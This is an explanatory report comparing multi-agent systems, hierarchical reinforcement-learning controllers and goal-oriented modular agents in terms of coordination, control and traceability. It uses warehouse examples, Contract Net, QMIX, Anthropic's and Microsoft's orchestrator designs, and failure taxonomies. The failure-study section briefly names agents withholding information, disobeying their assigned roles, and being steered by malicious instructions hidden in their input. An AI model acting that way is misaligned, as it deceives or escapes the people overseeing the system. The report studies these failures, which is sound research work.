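# Multi-agent systems, hierarchical reinforcement-learning controllers and goal-oriented modular agents: coordination, control and traceability compared

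## What are the three families, and how can they be compared?

The designers of an AI system that works towards a goal over many steps must choose which part of the system makes each decision, and there are three common ways to do this. A multi-agent system spreads the decisions over several agents that communicate. A hierarchical reinforcement-learning controller is a single trained controller with a slow upper level that picks intermediate targets and a fast lower level that reaches them. A goal-oriented modular agent is one agent built around an explicit goal, with separate parts for planning, execution, memory and checking. The choice affects how the parts work together, where a person can step in, and whether anyone can find the cause when a run goes wrong.

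### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent, broadly defined, is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and sees the result, in pursuit of a goal or a reward. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, the Gradient Institute's framework for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), counts self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation among the systems that run such a loop.

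An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. A programmer can write the policy by hand ("if the shelf is empty, try the next one"), or training can produce it. In reinforcement learning, the agent is trained using a reward, a number it receives after each action. The designers set this number high for outcomes they want, and training changes the policy so that the total reward tends to rise.

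Researchers usually write such a problem as a Markov decision process, which has five ingredients:

- a set of states $S$, the situations that can arise;
- a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward $R(s, a, s')$ for that transition;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

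The aim is to find a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the same reward now. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the agent needs no memory of how it got there. In the textbook case of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the state is the pole's angle and angular velocity plus the cart's position and speed. The actions are a push to the left or right, and the reward is 1 for each step the pole stays up.

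Most real agents cannot see the whole state. A robot's camera, for example, does not show the next aisle. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, the agent receives only an observation instead of the full state. Memory matters here because earlier observations carry information about what the agent cannot see now.

### Language models as agents

A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs tool calls to act. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026), a survey of 22 such systems, describes how these calls work. The prompt specifies the available tools and how to call them. The model outputs a call with suitable parameters, and the surrounding software, which holds the code and the credentials, runs the tool. The result can then go into the model's next prompt.

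That surrounding software is the harness. It runs the loop, supplies the tools and enforces permissions, and developers can add checkpoints where a person must approve an action. (Reid and colleagues call the part that supplies tools and memory the "scaffold" and keep "harness" for the part that runs the loop. This report uses "harness" for both, for convenience.) *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) compares OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source OpenCode with Ark, a much smaller research prototype, and finds that all three are built around an ordinary while loop in which the language model picks the next tool at every pass.

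A language-model agent is a language model in a harness that lets it act, see the result and act again. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write this loop in the notation of a partially observable decision process. At step $t$, the agent updates its memory $M_t$ with the new observation $O_t$. It then samples a piece of reasoning, $Z_t \sim P_\theta(Z_t \mid M_t, O_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and then an action, $A_t \sim \pi_\theta(A_t \mid Z_t, M_t)$. Unlike the pole-balancer, this agent has a reasoning step between observing and acting. The definition contains no reward, and the agent receives its goal as text.

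The contrast between "learned by reward" and "built on a language model" is weaker than the surveys make it look. Arunkumar and colleagues present language-model agents as a third paradigm, after symbolic rules and reinforcement learning, in which design effort moves from training policies to writing prompts and connecting tools. This fairly describes what application developers do. But Reid and colleagues attribute much of the skill of current agents to work inside the companies that train the models, including reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

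### Where the decision is divided

A multi-agent system is divided into two or more agents, each with its own decision loop and memory, that act in a shared environment and may exchange messages. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes the classical form as agents with private memory, a communication channel and a control policy. Reid and colleagues consider two agents linked even if they only read and write the same files, because each can change what the other does or knows. They also count two running copies of one design as two agents. In the Research feature of the AI company Anthropic, for example, Weber describes a lead agent that breaks up a question, sends subagents to search in parallel and merges what they find. Such a lead agent is an orchestrator, an agent that assigns subtasks to others and combines their results.

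A hierarchical reinforcement-learning controller is a single controller that learns from reward and divides its decisions by time scale. The upper level occasionally chooses a subgoal (an intermediate target) or a skill, and the lower level makes more frequent decisions to carry it out. For example, when a four-legged robot crosses a cluttered room, the upper level might pick a spot on the floor to head for every second or so, while the lower level sets the joints many times a second.

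A goal-oriented modular agent is a single agent with an explicit goal that divides its work by function, with separate parts to remember, plan, execute and check. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, gives the example of an agent that looks after the power systems of a fleet of electric vehicles. When a temperature alert arrives, a goal manager turns it into a diagnosis task and a planner drafts a hypothesis with tests to run. A verifier compares the draft with known failure modes and company policy, and an execution gateway runs only the commands that pass its checks.

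Whether a system is a multi-agent system or a modular agent depends on what counts as an agent, and the literature does not agree on a definition. Weber counts any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. By that definition, if the planner and the verifier in the vehicle example are both language-model calls, they are two agents and the fleet monitor is a multi-agent system. Reid and colleagues count only components that plan, act and observe in a loop. Their definition is more useful here, with private memory added as a condition. A verifier that checks each plan once, returns yes or no and retains nothing is then a module, while a reviewer that opens files, runs tests and decides for itself when it has enough evidence is an agent, even if both use the same language model.

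Multi-agent systems pass messages between agents, hierarchical controllers pass subgoals between levels, and modular agents pass plan steps between modules. The main reason for sorting systems this way is that a person can hope to read, record or block what is passed. How readable it is varies a good deal. A message in English is easy to follow, but a subgoal inside a learned controller may be a list of numbers that nobody assigned a meaning to.

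### Coordination, control and traceability

Three questions apply to any system with parts, whatever the parts consist of.

*Coordination* is how the parts divide the work and fit their actions together. It includes who or what assigns each part its job, and how each part receives information about what the others have done.

*Control* is the means by which a person or another component can direct, limit or stop the system. We assess it by asking at which points someone can intervene and whether the intervention takes effect soon enough to matter.

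*Traceability* is how far someone can use the records to follow an outcome back to the component and step that caused it. It depends on the trace, which is the stored, ordered record of inputs, outputs, messages, tool calls and results. Failure attribution is researchers' term for identifying the component and step responsible for a failure.

A system can have either control or traceability without the other. If a robot has a stop button but no log, an operator can stop it but can't trace what it did. An overnight job that logs everything but runs unattended is traceable, but nobody is there to intervene while it runs.

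Reid and colleagues divide the same topics slightly differently. Their "oversight" covers both seeing what agents do and being able to intervene, so it includes parts of both control and traceability. Their "attribution" assigns causal responsibility to agents and to the people or organisations on whose behalf they act. They treat attribution for a single agent as straightforward record keeping, and warn that some multi-agent failures have no single faulty step. The warning is sound, but their view of single-agent attribution seems too optimistic. A log can list every action of a modular agent without showing whether the planner made a bad plan or the memory supplied an outdated fact, and a learned controller's log may contain no reasons at all.

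Architecture alone does not settle the comparison either. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) examines whether a system's intermediate work stays buried in prompts and transcripts or exists as separate, replayable steps with declared dependencies. Two systems with identical parts could differ in this respect.

### Other ways to draw the lines

The threefold division is one of several. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* observes that most surveys of language-model agents classify by capabilities such as planning, reflection, memory and tool use. Even among works that set out to classify architectures, Nowaczyk's five families, the five types in *Agentic Frameworks for Reasoning Tasks* (Rasheed, Sami and colleagues, 2026) and the five classes in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) do not match.

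| Work | What it sorts | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Nowaczyk | Design patterns | Tool-using; memory-augmented; planning and self-improvement; multi-agent; embodied or web agents |
| Rasheed and colleagues | 22 software toolkits for building agents | Single-agent; role-based multi-agent; hierarchical; modular; graph-based |
| Syed and colleagues | Language-model systems and their trust problems | Single agent alternating reasoning and action; hierarchical multi-agent; collaborative peers; human-in-the-loop; fully autonomous pipeline |

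AutoGen, a toolkit for building teams of agents, is classed as role-based in the second row and hierarchical in the third. Syed and colleagues' last two classes describe how closely people supervise a system, not how its parts fit together. Nowaczyk's families overlap because one agent can use tools, keep a memory and belong to a team. The chapter therefore adds five facets that apply to any system: reasoning mode, memory strategy, control structure, the kinds of action available, and safeguards. Arunkumar and colleagues describe agents along six dimensions instead of sorting them into families.

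At the other extreme, Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025), in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, make a single distinction between an "AI agent", which works alone with tools, and "agentic AI", in which several specialised agents coordinate. Weber notes that other authors use "agentic AI" to include single agents as well, so the term is unclear unless its author defines it.

"Hierarchical" is the word most likely to mislead. Rasheed and colleagues use it for multi-agent systems in which planning agents are placed above executing agents. These agents need not have learned their division of labour from reward. No row of the table has a separate class for hierarchical reinforcement-learning controllers. *Smart Adaptive Computing Across the Continuum* (2026), which concerns software that allocates computing resources between small devices and data centres, does cover both reinforcement learning and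 language models. Its axes include how many entities decide and what role, if any, a language model plays, but not the time scale of a decision.

Sorting systems by where the decision is divided lets a reader compare learned controllers with language-model agents, but it has its own drawbacks. It does not account for how much memory an agent has or how often a person checks on it. A fixed workflow, in which a programmer sets the order of steps in advance, also does not fit well into this scheme.

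A system can belong to more than one family. For example, each robot in a team can be a modular agent that leaves its movements to a learned two-level controller. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) notes that an agent need not contain a language model and can run on rules, a reinforcement-learning policy, or a mixture. For nested designs, which are common, Weber suggests classifying a system by the level its user deals with and recording the rest as a property of the inner parts. That works for a product catalogue, but it hides too much when comparing control and traceability, because the fault may lie in an inner part. It is safer to ask the three questions about each division separately.

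### A warehouse order

Suppose a warehouse has to pack items A, B and C into one box before a courier leaves at noon. The items are in three aisles. We can write this task as a Markov decision process. The state includes where the items and robots are, what each robot carries, what is in the box and how much time remains. The actions are to move, grip, release and seal the box. Transitions are uncertain because a gripper sometimes drops things and a pallet may block an aisle. The reward is 1 if the sealed box holds all three items by noon, and 0 otherwise.

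A multi-agent system might use three robots, one for each item, which exchange messages about which robot is fetching what and which goes first at the packing table. A hierarchical reinforcement-learning controller could do the whole job with one robot. Its upper level would choose "fetch B", and its lower level would work the wheels and gripper until the robot holds B. A goal-oriented modular agent could also run a single robot. It would store the goal "A, B and C in the box by noon". Its planner would list the steps, its executor would issue the commands, its memory would keep track of what is already in the box, and its checker would compare the box with the order before sealing.

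Suppose the courier drives off with a box that holds only A and B. Coordination concerns which part of the system was supposed to bring C, and how the other parts could have detected that it was not coming. Control concerns whether the shift manager, who noticed the gap at ten to twelve, could have held the box or sent a robot back, and through which part of the system. Traceability concerns whether someone reading the records the next morning could tell if the system never assigned C, dropped it in the aisle, or put it in another customer's box.

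## How do separate agents coordinate in a multi-agent system?

Three robots filling the same warehouse order need a way to decide which robot fetches which item, so that they don't repeat or block each other's work. Designers have tried writing rules for bargaining over tasks, training the agents together until their actions fit together, and letting language models send each other text.

### Bidding for tasks

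Reid Smith designed the Contract Net protocol for networks of processors that share no memory and have no central controller. In *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980), he starts from what he calls the connection problem, in which an agent with a task needs to find a suitable idle agent and an idle agent needs to find a suitable task. His solution resembles a firm putting work out to tender. The agent with the task is the manager, and the agent that carries it out is the contractor. These roles apply to a single task, so an agent can manage one task while working on another.

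The negotiation has four steps:

1. *Announce.* The manager sends out a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain, and a deadline.
2. *Bid.* Each agent checks whether it is eligible and ranks the task against others it has heard about. When it is free, it can bid by describing its relevant abilities.
3. *Award.* The manager ranks the bids and sends the winner the data it needs to begin. It need not wait for the deadline if a satisfactory bid arrives early.
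4. *Report.* The contractor sends back its result, with interim reports along the way if the manager wants them.

A contractor can split its task and invite bids on the pieces, which makes it the manager of those pieces. If the original manager cancels the contract, the contractor stops work and its outstanding subcontracts end too.

In the warehouse, suppose the packing station is the manager and three carts bid the number of minutes they would need to fetch each item:

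| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Cart 2 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Cart 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

The station awards A to cart 1, B to cart 2 and C to cart 3. The carts work at the same time, so the order is complete after 4 minutes. No other allocation could be faster, because every cart needs at least 4 minutes to fetch A.

If the station contacts each cart separately, it sends 9 announcements (three items to three carts). The carts return 9 bids and the station sends 3 awards, which makes 21 messages before any work starts. For $m$ tasks and $n$ carts, the total is $2mn + m$. Smith also allows broadcasts, which would reduce the announcements to 3 and the total to 15.

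When a manager awards each item separately to the fastest bidder, the order can take longer than necessary. Suppose cart 2 could fetch A in 3 minutes instead of 6. It would then make the best bid for both A and B, win both, and take 6 minutes to fetch them one after the other while cart 1 stood idle. Giving A to cart 1 would still finish the order in 4 minutes. Smith knew that one agent could win several contracts, because bids in his protocol are binding and an agent can have more than one outstanding. He accepted the uneven load because letting agents refuse awards would require more messages.

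Letting both sides choose helps when they use different criteria. In Smith's example, a vehicle-tracking network, neither side has enough information to make the whole decision well alone. Processors without sensors announce a listening task, and sensor stations bid to the nearest processor to keep communication reliable. Each processor then picks bidders that cover its area with a good mix of sensors.

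The protocol also lets the manager recover from problems. If nobody bids, the manager can ask agents to reply at once, saying whether they are busy, are ineligible or rank other tasks higher. It can then wait or relax its conditions. If a contractor fails, the manager can detect this and announce the task again.

Smith considers the protocol best suited to problems that break into fairly independent subtasks. The warehouse calculation likewise assumes that carts never hold each other up in an aisle, and that their bids are accurate. Alenezi (2026) notes in *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* that designers of language-model teams also use market-style bidding. A cart can calculate its travel time from a map, but a language model's claim to be good at a task is much harder to check.

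### Learning from a shared reward

Agents can also learn to coordinate. Researchers usually describe this problem as a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, which extends the single-agent version to several agents with different views of the world. It consists of:

- a set of states $S$ and $n$ agents, each with its own set of actions $A_i$;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, which depend on what all the agents do;
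- a private observation $o_i$ for each agent, with probabilities $O(o_1, \dots, o_n \mid s', a_1, \dots, a_n)$;
- one reward $R(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$ that all the agents share;
- a discount factor $\gamma$.

Each agent follows a policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, where $h_i$ is the history of its own observations and actions. The aim is still to maximise the expected discounted reward, but over a set of policies instead of one. In the warehouse, each cart sees only its own aisle, and all three carts receive the same reward for the finished box. If the carts can exchange messages, sending a message counts as an action, and the message becomes part of the receiving cart's observation.

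This is much harder than the single-agent problem because each agent must choose without knowing what the others have seen. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that even the two-agent version with a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, and exact solutions are feasible only for very small problems. The shared reward also makes it hard to judge each agent's contribution. When the box is late, all three carts receive 0, including the two that did their jobs.

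A common approach is *centralised training with decentralised execution*. The agents train in a simulator, where the training algorithm can use the full state and every agent's observations. During execution, each agent chooses its actions using only its own history.

QMIX, which Tabish Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a well-known method for training agents to coordinate. Each agent has a network that uses the agent's history $h_i$ to give each possible action $a_i$ a score, $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$. During training, a mixing network combines the scores of the chosen actions into one estimate, $Q_{tot}$, of the discounted reward the team can expect. The algorithm compares this estimate with the reward the team receives plus the discounted estimate for the next step, and adjusts all the networks to reduce the difference. The adjustment passes back through the mixing network, so each agent's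 scores change according to how much they affected the estimate.

The mixing network must satisfy one condition:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

QMIX combines the agents' scores into a team estimate, $Q_{tot}$, using a mixing network with only non-negative weights, so raising one agent's score can never lower the team's estimate. A further network sets those weights from the full state. If every agent picks its own highest-scoring action, together they choose the best joint action according to $Q_{tot}$. Suppose the mixing rule for two carts is $Q_{tot} = 2Q_1 + Q_2$. Cart 1 scores "go" at 3 and "wait" at 1, and cart 2 scores "go" at 2 and "wait" at 4. The best pair is for cart 1 to go and cart 2 to wait, with a total of 10, and each cart can choose its action without consulting the other. With three carts and five actions each, the carts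 need to compare only 15 scores instead of 125 joint actions. The mixing network is needed only during training.

The condition also limits what QMIX can represent. Suppose two carts meet at a narrow aisle. The team gets 1 if exactly one cart goes, 0 if both wait, and −1 if they collide. Cart 1 should therefore go only if cart 2 waits. But under QMIX's condition, if "go" scores higher than "wait" for cart 1, the estimated team value of "go" must be at least as high as that of "wait" whatever cart 2 does. The mixing network therefore has to get at least one of the four values wrong. It may still settle on a good pair of actions, but the method doesn't guarantee it. Later methods loosen the restriction, including a weighted version of QMIX that Rashid and colleagues published in 2020.

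Agents trained this way can coordinate without sending messages, which saves time but leaves an observer little to inspect, because the division of labour is implicit in the networks' weights. It may also stop working if the team changes, and adding a fourth cart would usually require more training. In a contract net, a new agent can join by listening for task announcements and bidding.

### Four ways to connect language models

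Language-model agents can exchange ordinary text, so developers can connect them in almost any pattern. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a team by its agents, their shared environment, its topology (which agents can send messages to which others) and its orchestration policy. This policy determines how the team combines its results, whether an orchestrator can overrule a worker, what the agents retain between rounds and when the team stops.

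Kim and colleagues compare four topologies. In an *independent* team, the workers tackle the task separately and a final step collects their answers. The researchers made this step join the answers without comparing them, to isolate the effect of working in parallel. In a *centralised* team, all messages pass through an orchestrator. In a *decentralised* team, the agents are peers who share findings or debate over several rounds until they reach a consensus. A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator but also lets workers contact each other.

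The number of links grows faster among peers than under an orchestrator. An orchestrator with $n$ workers needs $n$ links. Among $n$ peers, each agent can pair with $n-1$ others, but the product $n(n-1)$ counts every pair twice, so there are $n(n-1)/2$ links.

| Topology | Links between agents | $n = 3$ | $n = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Centralised | $n$ | 3 | 10 |
| Decentralised | $n(n-1)/2$ | 3 | 45 |
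| Hybrid, with all workers linked | $n + n(n-1)/2$ | 6 | 55 |

The table counts a two-way connection as one link. *Agents that Matter* (2026) uses the same four topologies but counts each direction separately, so it gets twice as many links. The hybrid row is an upper limit because Kim and colleagues' version links only some of the workers.

The number of links is a poor guide to the amount of communication, because a team may use the same link many times. An orchestrator that holds $r$ rounds with $n$ workers needs about $rn$ exchanges. Kim and colleagues measured coordination overhead relative to a single agent and found slightly more in centralised teams (285%) than in decentralised ones (263%). Independent teams had 58% and hybrid teams 515%. Whether the extra work improves the result depends heavily on the task.

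Arunkumar and colleagues describe chains, in which each agent passes its work to the next, so $n$ agents need only $n-1$ links. Rausch and Wittek (2026), in *Describing Agentic AI Systems with C4*, distinguish orchestration, where a conductor delegates the work, from choreography, where agents react to events such as a change to a shared file. One of their industrial examples is an orchestrated app for pricing used goods. Its conductor turns an analysis of the seller's photos into a search query, sends it to one agent that searches eBay and another that searches Amazon, then merges and filters the results. In a choreographed version, the search agents might start whenever a new query appeared in a shared folder.

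Practitioners use hierarchies, teams of peers and hybrids, according to *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 138 conference talks from September 2024 to September 2025. A recurring strategy was to start with very few agents and add more only when the gain was measurable. Conference speakers may be more willing to discuss successes than failures, so the talks are better evidence of what companies build than of what works.

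### What a message leaves out

A single agent can look back over everything it has seen that still fits in the model's context window (the limited amount of text the model can take in at once). An agent in a team has only its own history and whatever the others send it. To share what it knows, an agent has to compress it into a message, which loses some of the information. Kim and colleagues call this a "coordination tax".

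We can write the message as $m = g(h)$, where $h$ is the sender's history and $g$ is the function that summarises it. If two histories produce the same message, the receiver cannot tell them apart and must respond to both in the same way. For example, a cart might report that "aisle 3 is blocked" because a forklift is about to move a pallet or because a shelf has collapsed. The packing station should wait in the first case and send another cart by a different route in the second. It cannot tell which to do if the message leaves out the cause, even if the cart saw what happened.

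The sending agent has to guess what the receiving agent will need. A summary of a long search will probably include the answer, but it may omit failed searches, doubts about a source, or the conditions under which the answer holds. Sending the whole history would avoid this, but the receiver would have to read all of it, and one reason for dividing the work was to avoid filling a single context window. Some information loss is therefore part of the design, and it is difficult to choose what to leave out.

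### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the Research feature, a centralised team in which a lead agent directs subagents. The lead agent first makes a plan and saves it to an external memory, because the system cuts off its context beyond 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It then creates subagents, usually three to five at a time, and gives each one an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover. The subagents search, assess the results and return their findings. The lead agent then decides whether it needs more research and can create more subagents. When it has enough, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

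In early versions of Anthropic's system, the lead agent sometimes gave its subagents assignments with too little detail, such as to research "the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The lead agent also created as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. Anthropic then added rules of thumb to the prompt: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

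Subagents can save reports, code or data to files and send the lead agent a reference, which reduces the information lost through repeated summaries. Anyone who needs the original can then open it instead of relying on the lead agent's summary.

A team with Claude Opus 4 as its lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. The company also reports that running subagents and tool calls in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions. However, single agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many.

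The 90.2% gain is weak evidence that teamwork itself helps, because the team probably used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. Separate context windows let a team use more tokens than one agent could, which is a real benefit, but a fairer test of the architecture would give both systems the same token limit. The results also come from models that Anthropic has since replaced.

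In the system Anthropic describes, the lead agent waits for each group of subagents to finish. It can't redirect the subagents while they work, the subagents can't coordinate with each other, and one slow search can hold up the whole system. Anthropic considered running everything concurrently but expected this to make it harder to combine results, keep information consistent and contain errors. It also advises against multi-agent systems for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, such as most coding tasks.

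### Magentic-One's two records

Magentic-One, which Microsoft Research released in 2024, also has an orchestrator, but it directs one worker at a time and keeps a written record of the team's progress. One worker operates a web browser, another reads files and a third writes code. A fourth component runs the code in a terminal. Microsoft also calls this component an agent, but it contains no language model and makes no decisions, so it is a tool by the definition used here.

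The orchestrator begins with a *task ledger*, which lists the facts in the request, facts to look up, facts it can derive by calculation or reasoning, and its educated guesses. The orchestrator then writes a plan in ordinary language that says which workers should do what.

Next, it starts a loop based on a second record, the *progress ledger*. At each pass, the orchestrator answers five questions:

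- Is the request complete?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which worker should act next?
- What should that worker do?

The orchestrator sends the instruction, waits for the result and answers the questions again. If the team is stuck or repeating itself, the orchestrator increases a counter. Once the counter passes a small limit, the orchestrator leaves the loop, analyzes what went wrong, updates the task ledger and writes a new plan.

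Suppose a user asks what a courier charged for a delivery in March. The orchestrator guesses that the price is on the courier's website, but the browsing worker keeps reaching a login page. After several attempts, the orchestrator drops that guess and writes a new plan for the file worker to find the invoice.

The ledgers directly address a common problem: an agent working on a subtask may not detect that it is making no progress. But the orchestrator's language model fills them in, and it can make mistakes. If it wrongly marks the request as complete, the run ends with the error uncorrected. Having workers take turns makes the sequence of events easier to follow than in Anthropic's system, but it takes longer than running searches in parallel.

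Both systems rely on prompts to tell the orchestrator how to delegate, although researchers have also begun to train orchestrators by reward.

### How language-model teams fail

The best-known study of these failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025). Cemri and colleagues closely analysed 150 traces with expert annotators and developed a list of 14 failure modes, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They then built a dataset of more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven popular multi-agent frameworks. The tasks included coding, mathematics and general assistance, and the models included GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama.

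| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
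| Task verification | Stopping too early; missing or incomplete checks; incorrect checks |

The annotators' agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and is calculated as $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 means that the annotators agreed 94% of the time. This shows that trained people can apply the categories consistently. It is weaker evidence about the labels in the full dataset because, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a language model labeled all 1,642 traces.

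The three groups suggest different places to look for a remedy: the instructions each agent receives, the exchanges between agents, and the check on the final result. Several entries also relate to the systems described above. Anthropic's subagents duplicated each other's searches because their instructions were vague, and Magentic-One uses its progress ledger to check for repeated steps. But a failure mode describes what went wrong in a run, not necessarily why. *LumiMAS* (2025), for example, links drifting from the task both to a model's hallucinations and to malicious instructions hidden in its input, which call for very different responses.

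Later work has also shown that some of these modes are common in successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own investigation agents. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps occurred in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones, so repetition may often be a normal part of exploring a problem. Incorrect checks distinguished the two much better, occurring in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Even this gap needs some caution, because when a team submits a wrong answer, it is easy to blame its checking afterwards, whatever caused the error.

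Small samples can miss rare types of failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad categories and 26 detailed ones. A random sample of 50 runs contained all the broad categories but only 81% of the detailed ones, and a sample of 200 contained 92%. The rarest included agents that agreed too readily with others and agents that refused to change their minds. If the same is true of Cemri and colleagues' data, their 150 traces were probably enough to establish the three main groups but may have missed some rare types of failure. Detailed labels are also less reliable when language models assign them. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different models disagreed about the specific causes of the same failures, which makes it harder to identify the agent responsible.

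The most substantial change is in the kind of team studied. Cemri and colleagues studied agents that shared an orchestrator and a workspace, while *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that act for different people or organisations and keep their information private. Three of the original failure modes, including losing the conversation history, do not arise in these teams because the agents have no shared conversation. New ones appear, such as a team never discovering that one of its members has a needed ability. Smith described this connection problem in 1980. His contract net handled it by announcing each task and letting suitable agents come forward, whereas an orchestrator that picks workers from a list has to know in advance what each of them can do.

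## How does a hierarchical reinforcement-learning controller divide a task?

A hierarchical reinforcement-learning controller divides a task by time scale rather than among agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a drone whose controller acts every 0.03 seconds, so a 30-second mission contains 1,000 decisions. If an upper level picked a skill once a second, it would make only 30 decisions. This makes it easier to learn from a reward that arrives at the end, because training has to divide the credit among 30 choices instead of 1,000. The lower level still makes 1,000 decisions, but it can learn from much nearer targets.

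### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave skills the form that much later work uses. They call a skill an option and define it by three things, $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$:

- $I$, the set of states in which the option may start;
- $\pi$, the policy that chooses actions while the option runs;
- $\beta(s)$, the probability that the option ends when it reaches state $s$.

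For "fetch A" in the warehouse, $I$ could contain every state in which A is on its shelf and the robot's gripper is empty. The policy $\pi$ controls the wheels and gripper. The ending probability $\beta$ is 1 when the robot holds A or finds the aisle blocked, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary action counts as an option that always ends after one step, so the upper level can choose between "fetch A" and "move forward".

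The upper level learns a value $Q(s,o)$ for each option $o$ in each state $s$. This is the discounted reward it can expect if it starts the option there and chooses well afterwards. When an option ends after $k$ steps in state $s'$, the update is

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\right].$$

Here $r$ is the discounted sum of the $k$ rewards along the way. The expression $r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o')$ is called the target, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old value moves towards it. The same rule works for single actions, with $k = 1$.

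Suppose the designers want a fast robot and give it a reward of −1 for every step. "Fetch A" takes 4 steps, the discount factor is 0.9, and the best option available afterwards has a value of −5. The reward along the way is

$$r = -1 - 0.9 - 0.81 - 0.729 = -3.439,$$

and the target is $-3.439 + 0.9^4 \times (-5) \approx -6.72$. If the old value was −8 and the learning rate is 0.5, the value moves halfway to the target, to about −7.36. The fetch went better than the upper level had estimated, so "fetch A" becomes a little more attractive in that state.

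This update uses only the option's result, not the individual wheel and gripper commands. Sutton and colleagues also give a version that, after every action, updates all the options that would have chosen that action, including ones the robot is not running. In one of their tests, an agent that picked only single actions, at random, learned the values of options it had never selected.

MAXQ, which Thomas Dietterich published in 2000, splits the value into two parts. It arranges a task as a tree of subtasks and writes the value of doing subtask $a$ as part of a parent task $p$ as

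$$Q(p,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(p,s,a).$$

$V$ is the expected reward during the subtask, and $C$ is the expected discounted reward from completing the rest of the parent task. In the example above, the target of −6.72 consists of −3.44 for fetching A and −3.28 for everything after it. The robot can reuse the first number in any order that includes A and needs to relearn only the second. An engineer can also use the split to see whether the controller predicts a long fetch or a long job afterwards.

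Options help more when they end in useful places. Sutton and colleagues tested them in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, with two options for each room, one leading to each exit. When the goal was in a hallway, a planner using these options had a complete, optimal plan after two rounds of calculation. With single moves alone, two rounds gave accurate values only for cells within two moves of the goal. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the planner needed single moves as well as the hallway options, because none of those options ended at the goal.

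Even well-placed options can cost something. In a second test, the agent had options that drove straight to one of seven landmarks. The best route from landmark to landmark took 600 steps, while the best possible route took 425. (Letting the agent drop an option early, whenever another looked better, reduced the 600 to 474.)

### Managers and workers

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Dayan and Hinton proposed an upper level that acts as a manager and sets subgoals, instead of choosing from a list of finished skills. The lower level is a worker that learns to reach whatever subgoal it receives. There can be several layers, each managing the one below.

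Under *reward hiding*, one of the design's two rules, the manager rewards the worker for reaching the subgoal, whether or not the whole task succeeds. The worker earns its full reward if the robot reaches the aisle the manager chose, even if it is the wrong aisle, but earns nothing if the robot misses its subgoal and happens to complete the order anyway. This helps at the start of training, when most of the manager's choices are bad, because the worker can become good at driving around the warehouse before the robot has ever packed a box.

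Under *information hiding*, each level receives only the detail it needs. The manager's view divides the warehouse into a few large areas and leaves out the route the worker took. The worker has no access to the orders given to the manager.

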